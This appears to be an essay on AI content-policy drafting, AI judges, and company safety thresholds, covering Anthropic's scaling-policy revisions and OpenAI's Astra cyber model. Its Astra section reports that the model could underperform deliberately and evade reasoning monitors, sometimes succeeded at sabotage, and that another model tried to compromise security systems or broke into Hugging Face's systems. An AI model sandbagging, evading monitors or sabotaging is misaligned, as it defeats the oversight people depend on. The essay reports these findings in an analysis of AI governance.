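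In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it wrote one. The judge o3 approved the response because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. Zhang and colleagues checked such disputes and concluded that most came from different readings of the text, not from oversights. More capable models might therefore still disagree, even if they make fewer mistakes.

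The requests in that experiment forced the chatbot to choose between competing values, so they were harder than most. AI judges did better in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), where five models agreed with one another 89% of the time (kappa 0.76) and their majority matched the human majority on 92% of 500 replies. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI judges and people gave a reply the same severity score 87% of the time, compared with 84% for two people, though the sample was only 80. So an AI judge may be an adequate substitute for a human rater, but using one doesn't solve the problem that human raters disagree about borderline cases.

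### When the harm is rare

Even a definition that everyone applies identically can produce mostly wrong flags if the harm is rare. Suppose one message in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million messages there are 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 99. It also flags about 10,000 of the harmless ones. When it flags a message, it is therefore right only about 1% of the time:

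99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01

In a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, the same classifier would look almost perfect, catching 495 of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging at most one harmless one. A company that relied on this test might ban users automatically and punish about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. If staff checked every flag instead, at one minute each, the 10,099 flags would take one person about four working weeks, and staff would disagree about the borderline ones.

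*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with posts from the social network Bluesky. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the researchers judged 84% to be harmful, and 88% of the posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged were harmful. Among randomly chosen posts, only 2.7% were harmful, and 55% of the posts the model flagged were harmful. The 55% figure is rough because the random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, and some of the drop from 88% may come from differences in the posts themselves.

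### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish between *rules*, which depend on facts that people can check, and *standards*, which call for judgement. The EU's ban on undressing tools contains both. Its list of intimate body parts works as a rule, while its reference to "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which it doesn't define, is a standard.

Different people can apply a rule fairly consistently, but others can evade it, as a developer can evade the EU ban by having its tool generate images of people in bikinis instead of nudes. A rule also covers cases its writers would have excused if they had thought of them. A standard can cover a new form of evasion without an amendment, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

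*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently AI judges apply broad principles. The researchers asked five open-weight models whether replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

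The researchers then had a model redraft some of the worst principles. One draft replaced a duty to "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights with a ban on infringing them. Disagreement between 12 ways of interpreting the principle fell by about 70%, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. The meaning may still have changed, because a chatbot with a duty to respect privacy might have to warn a user who is about to post a friend's address, while one that must only avoid infringing privacy could stay silent.

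Vague wording also makes a text easier to approve, a point He and colleagues make about laws. A company's policy, legal and product teams may quickly agree on "respect privacy" while meaning different things by it, which moderators discover only when they apply the rule.

### One rule in three drafts

Suppose a company wants its chatbot not to help people track down someone who doesn't want to be found. Its policy team writes three drafts:

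- *Draft 1*: Do not help locate a private person.
- *Draft 2*: Do not reveal the home address, workplace or current location of a named person who does not hold public office.
- *Draft 3*: Do not reveal where a particular person lives or can regularly be found, whether or not the user names them and whatever reason the user gives. If the user may have a legitimate need, explain an official way to make contact. Before answering a question about places, consider whether the conversation suggests that the user is looking for someone.

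The table shows what each draft would have the chatbot do with the same six requests.

| Request | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man wants the new address of a woman who has left him | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| An adopted woman wants to find her brother | Unclear | Refuse | Explain how adoption contact registers work |
| A process server has court papers for a tenant who has moved | Unclear | Refuse | Explain how to ask the court for another way to deliver them |
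| A voter wants a councillor's home address, to check that she lives in the district | Unclear | Answer | Refuse, and suggest asking the election office |
| A user uploads a stranger's balcony selfie and asks which building it shows | Unclear | Answer | Refuse |
| A user asks which gyms near a certain office open at six | Answer | Answer | Depends on the conversation |

Raters using the first draft would disagree about whether a councillor is a private person and whether identifying a building counts as locating the woman on its balcony. They would also disagree about the case of the adopted woman, because the draft doesn't mention good reasons for a search.

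The second draft settles all six cases, but several of the answers are bad. It blocks the sister and lets anyone get the councillor's address, including someone who has threatened her. It's also easy to evade, because the man could upload a photograph instead of giving a name, or ask which bus stop is closest to the woman's home.

An important advantage of the third draft is that users gain nothing by lying. A man who pretends to be the woman's long-lost brother gets an explanation of contact registers, which leave the decision to her. The disadvantage is that people with honest reasons, such as a process server doing a lawful job, don't get the address either. Raters still need to use judgement on the gym question, because a user can combine harmless facts to work out someone's routine, and two raters could read the same conversation differently.

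A seventh request, from a patient asking which clinic her dentist has moved to, would expose a new flaw. The third draft requires the chatbot to refuse, since a dentist can regularly be found at work. The team could add an exception for workplaces that receive the public, then limit that exception to protect a dentist whose former husband is stalking her. Additions like these make policies long. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 26,000 words in Meta's content policy and 3,000 in Bluesky's. When they asked a model to cite the rules behind its decisions on 1,000 Bluesky posts, it left half of the 177 available rules uncited.

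### Examples, precedents and appeals

Published examples can show moderators where a line falls without adding another exception. In the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on random posts when given the written policy and 0.59 when given typical past decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both helped more than definitions of the labels alone. However, the examples cost nearly three times as much to process, and most of the open-weight models did better with written rules. Examples also pass on the bad judgement of whoever chose them, as when Meta's standards clearly told contractors which flirtatious replies to children they should approve.

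A *precedent* has more force than an illustration because later decision-makers are expected to follow it or explain why the new case is different. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes proposals to build AI rules from precedents, partly because people can agree on a case without agreeing on a principle, as Sunstein observed of judges. *Case as Judge* (2026) applies this idea in software that finds similar past cases and combines their labels. If a company changes its policy, it can relabel the cases without retraining the model.

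It is hard to decide which cases are similar. The adopted woman and a stalker posing as a sister could send identical messages. Software that compares wording would match the two cases, and the company can't check whether the sender is really a sister. An early mistake can also spread if later decisions copy it.

An appeal panel could correct such mistakes and publish its reasons, much as higher courts do. He and colleagues point out that the usual process for training a model on written principles has no equivalent. But a panel's decision can be final even if people still disagree with it. When two of the Bluesky researchers chose the better decision on posts where two models had disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. The human raters had reached 0.81 on the full collection of posts, where most cases were easier.

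Appeals would also give the panel a distorted sample. A process server who gets a refusal can complain, but a woman whose address the chatbot has revealed may never learn how her former partner found her. A panel that heard only appeals would see mostly excessive refusals and might loosen the rule as a result. It should also review a random sample of the requests that the chatbot answered.

### Red lines around a model's priorities

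*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026) proposes drawing red lines around a model's general priorities instead of around particular requests. Its test repeatedly makes a model choose between two values, such as security and independence, in invented situations from fields including medicine, law and defence. It calculates how often the model chooses each value. Similar tests measure which kinds of evidence and which sources the model prefers.

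The framework has 27 warning signs. One is that a model chooses security over another value at least 95% of the time, and another is that power ranks among the model's top five values. Lee put about 397,000 such choices to seven models. GPT-5-nano chose security 96.6% of the time and triggered eight warning signs, while four models came out as low risk.

The test is attractive because anyone can rerun it and count the results without asking raters whether a reply is harmful. Lee also argues that one limit on a model's priorities can cover an unlimited number of situations, including ones nobody has thought of. If so, a developer could notice a dangerous tendency during training, before the model had hurt anyone.

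That depends on whether a model's forced choices predict what it does in ordinary conversations, which Lee acknowledges still needs testing. The thresholds are also provisional, because they come from the same seven models. If all seven shared a dangerous priority, the framework would classify it as normal. The framework also shifts the disagreement about values rather than resolving it, since someone still had to decide that a high rank for power is a warning sign and a high rank for achievement isn't.

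A model's priorities would not determine its answers to the six requests either. A model that puts security first might refuse to find the tenant in order to protect him, or agree in order to uphold the courts. Lee presents the framework as an addition to rules about particular cases, and it seems most useful for choosing which models to test more closely.

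## What happens when a company reaches its own limit?

Even a clear limit protects nobody if the company drops it once a valuable model reaches it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached thresholds in their own safety frameworks since May 2025. Each time, the company kept the model and added safeguards, or promised to. Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but withdrew that promise before it had to decide whether to pause.

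### The first threshold Anthropic reached

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model had certain dangerous abilities. In May 2025 it applied the stricter safeguards for chemical and biological weapons without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it hadn't shown that the risk was high. The new safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model.

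Anthropic says it developed these classifiers to comply with its policy, which is reasonable evidence that a limit set in advance can change what a company builds. But this is Anthropic's own account, and nobody can observe what the company would have built without the policy.

That same month, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic made part of the standard easier to meet by amending a footnote on protecting model weights from theft. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Stopping every determined employee may have been unrealistic, but anyone who had relied on the original wording got less protection than it described, just as the standard began to apply.

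### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

The promise to pause mattered most for stronger models, whose safeguards Anthropic had not yet built. Under the old policy, Anthropic would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote contained an exception, though many readers thought the promise applied whatever rivals did. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that if it did this, it would press the US government to regulate.

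Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table shows the main changes. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analysed them in an article for GovAI, which gives their own views, not the organisation's.

| Question | Until February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic would pause training and release | It promises no pause, but explains its decisions in public risk reports |
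| Must it protect model weights from theft by states? | Yes, at higher capability levels | It recommends this for the whole industry |
| How do rivals affect its safeguards? | It starts with strong ones and may lower them if rivals have weaker ones | It starts with weaker ones and adds more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "nonbinding" but grades its own progress on. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

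Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If it stopped for a year to secure its models and nobody else did, less careful companies would build the strongest models, and Anthropic would be less able to study their dangers or influence how others handled them. Some protections may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

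Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence turned out to be too ambiguous. It is hard to persuade a government to restrict an industry on the grounds that one company can't rule out a risk. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people do dangerous biology, but the results didn't settle the question, and by the time such a study ends, the company has more powerful models.

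The old policy was meant to make Anthropic cautious, but it also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to stop development. This could have made its risk assessments less honest.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, then came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would break or escape through the footnote. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. But they worried that rivals would copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

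Critics reasonably reply to the collective-action argument that a pause by a leading developer would show that the developer took the danger seriously, and might prompt other companies and governments to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable, along with reasons for going ahead anyway, would attract far less attention. Some people also complained that Anthropic had let them believe its promise was firmer than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

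The dispute depends largely on whether the world is safer if Anthropic stays among the leaders than if it pauses. Outsiders can't easily test that, and any developer can make the same claim about itself. If five companies each continue because the other four would, they may all take a risk that none would have taken alone. This is a reason for common rules, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's argument obliged it to campaign for them harder than it had.

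### A threshold met by expectation

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would reach it if it had a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it came to "observe or expect" that the pace of progress in AI's abilities had doubled, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

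Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's filing with American securities regulators. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

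A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

There is a sensible reason to let an expectation count, because test results arrive after the research that produced them and a company that waits to observe a doubling will act late. METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement that the factor was less than 2 was therefore accurate, but no measurement of this kind is precise enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)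 agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

Forecasts are harder to check than test results. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR saw more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust either Anthropic or METR.

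Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to fairly little. The company has to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, which include keeping central records of important development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Under the old policy, reaching even a lower threshold for automated research required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Since version 3.0, the policy has instead recommended that the industry make a "strong argument" of that kind.

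### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic could improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

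A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The delay shows that it will sometimes accept a disadvantage that its rivals have not. But no limit set in advance required the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, and since February its policy has contained no promise to pause. In April the company added a sentence saying it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The delay is therefore evidence about the judgement of Anthropic's present leaders. They could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule, and so could their successors, who will also have shareholders to consider.

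### Astra crosses OpenAI's highest threshold

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyberattack ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

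OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules and continued the rest. The rules required isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of its written reasoning during training and testing.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Readers can disagree about whether a partial pause kept that promise. OpenAI can argue that it only had to specify the controls, and that it did so by listing them in the same announcement as its finding, so the duty to halt ended almost immediately. It had also not yet decided that Astra was Critical. Someone who read the promise as a safeguard for the public would probably have expected all work to stop until tests showed that the controls worked.

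On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had chained attacks to escape a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. In a separate test based on 20 recent browser flaws, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

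Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, Astra would comply with about 85 of every 1,000 such attempts, though separate filters might stop some of them. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it did not publish a numerical threshold for that judgment.

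One safeguard, monitoring a model's written reasoning, also appears to be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI answers that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. In one set of tests, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Both findings come from artificial tests, and the second concerns Astra's tendency to break restrictions, not its ability to evade monitors.

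The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, restrict access and spend heavily on monitoring. But the framework wasn't the only reason for OpenAI's caution. After other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company separately paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. It might have strengthened its security after that embarrassment even without a framework.

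### If a rival is less careful

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

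The reasoning is that if criminals can already use an unprotected model that is just as good as Astra, strict filters on Astra achieve little and mostly inconvenience honest security engineers. But suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 attacks in 100 and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 90. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 91 and still be more careful than its rival. If a third developer then used OpenAI's 91 to justify 85, the standard would have fallen twice, and each company could say it had added little to the existing danger.

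The conditions make such a slide less likely. The most useful one is the duty to announce a change, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has kept it. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has increased. It justified releasing Astra by the strength of its safeguards and did not rely on the clause.

### Limits that forbid and limits that trigger

A rule against producing CSAM forbids an outcome. A filter is only a way to obey that rule, so even a company with an excellent filter can't allow a little of the material. OpenAI's Critical threshold instead triggers a duty to add safeguards, and the company may release the model if its filter is good enough. People who hear that a company has a "red line" for cyberattacks may expect the first kind of limit when the company has written the second.

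A triggering limit suits cyber skills better than a ban would. Browser makers need to find hidden flaws before criminals do, and a model that can find them for an attacker can also find them for the maker. OpenAI also noticed Astra's skill at cyberattacks alongside a large improvement in ordinary programming, and a developer would struggle to remove one without damaging the other. Sexual images of children are different because no similar group has a legitimate need for them.

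This flexibility leaves the company with more to decide. With a ban, it mainly has to decide whether a case fits the definition, but with a triggering limit it also has to choose the safeguards and judge whether they are good enough. OpenAI made all of these decisions itself in the Astra case, while it was preparing to sell the model and had begun to rewrite the framework. A developer could limit its own discretion by stating the test and the pass mark beforehand, as xAI did with its limit of one forbidden answer in 20.

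A limit that triggers safeguards can still lead to a ban, as it does under the Seoul commitments when no safeguard is good enough. But the ban takes effect only if a company concludes that its own safeguards have failed, and the company would lose money by reaching that conclusion about a nearly finished product.

Limits that forbid a use outright have also held under pressure. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the company kept both. The bans were easier to defend in public than a threshold would have been, because anyone could see whether Anthropic had dropped them.

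### Who should set and check the limits?

Companies have the best information for judging whether they have reached their own limits, and they can act fastest. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra after a few days of testing and expert assessment, and a regulator would probably take longer. But companies profit from judging themselves leniently, and outside attention can matter more than an internal rule. Meta's staff had approved its rules for chatbots and children, and the company changed them only after a reporter asked about them.

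Independent evaluators can provide some of that attention. METR examined private data at Anthropic, publicly disagreed with part of the company's account and disclosed how much Anthropic had made it leave out. But it could not publish the redacted evidence or stop a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to choose friendly reviewers, but the reviews still depend on the company's permission.

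A government could go further by licensing evaluators, as many countries license financial auditors. It could decide what evaluators may see, prevent a company from dismissing an evaluator for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and withdraw the licence of one that passes everything. The state would not need to employ hundreds of AI specialists itself. But licensed evaluators would still depend on clients, and if only four companies build the strongest models, losing one would seriously reduce an evaluator's income. Someone would also have to decide what level of risk the evaluators should accept, which is a political question more than a technical one.

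Only governments can bind every developer in their territory, and Anthropic says it can't solve that part of the problem alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for American legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace development at the frontier. He opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A reader who doubts that claim will find it hard to see why a slower pace is enough.

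Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main feature | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
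| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | The new regulator could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval comes at release, after much of the internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models do to others unintentionally | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

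The Astra case shows why the last two limitations matter. OpenAI's first pause applied to internal work, weeks before release, because a model that can break into well-defended systems may be dangerous while its developers are still testing it. Eighteen months is about 20 times as long as OpenAI took between its first warning and a public product.

A fourth bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would ban systems instead of triggering safeguards. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the definition would cover existing products. If that is right, the bill has the usual weakness of a ban, which is that what it covers depends entirely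 on the definition.

Opponents of stronger regulation also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A company with billions in revenue can afford resident evaluators and a legal department, but a new competitor may not be able to. Legislators could answer part of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, whose developers are almost necessarily wealthy. They would also have to keep those developers from writing the tests.

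An official with a vague power to block "dangerous" models could also use it against a developer whose chatbot had offended the president. The administration that would appoint the new regulator had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused its contract terms, and a federal judge called one version of that label retaliation. Congress could make such misuse less likely by stating the grounds for blocking a model, requiring written reasons and letting the developer appeal quickly to a court. Judges would then need a definition of unacceptable risk that they could apply to a model they had never seen.
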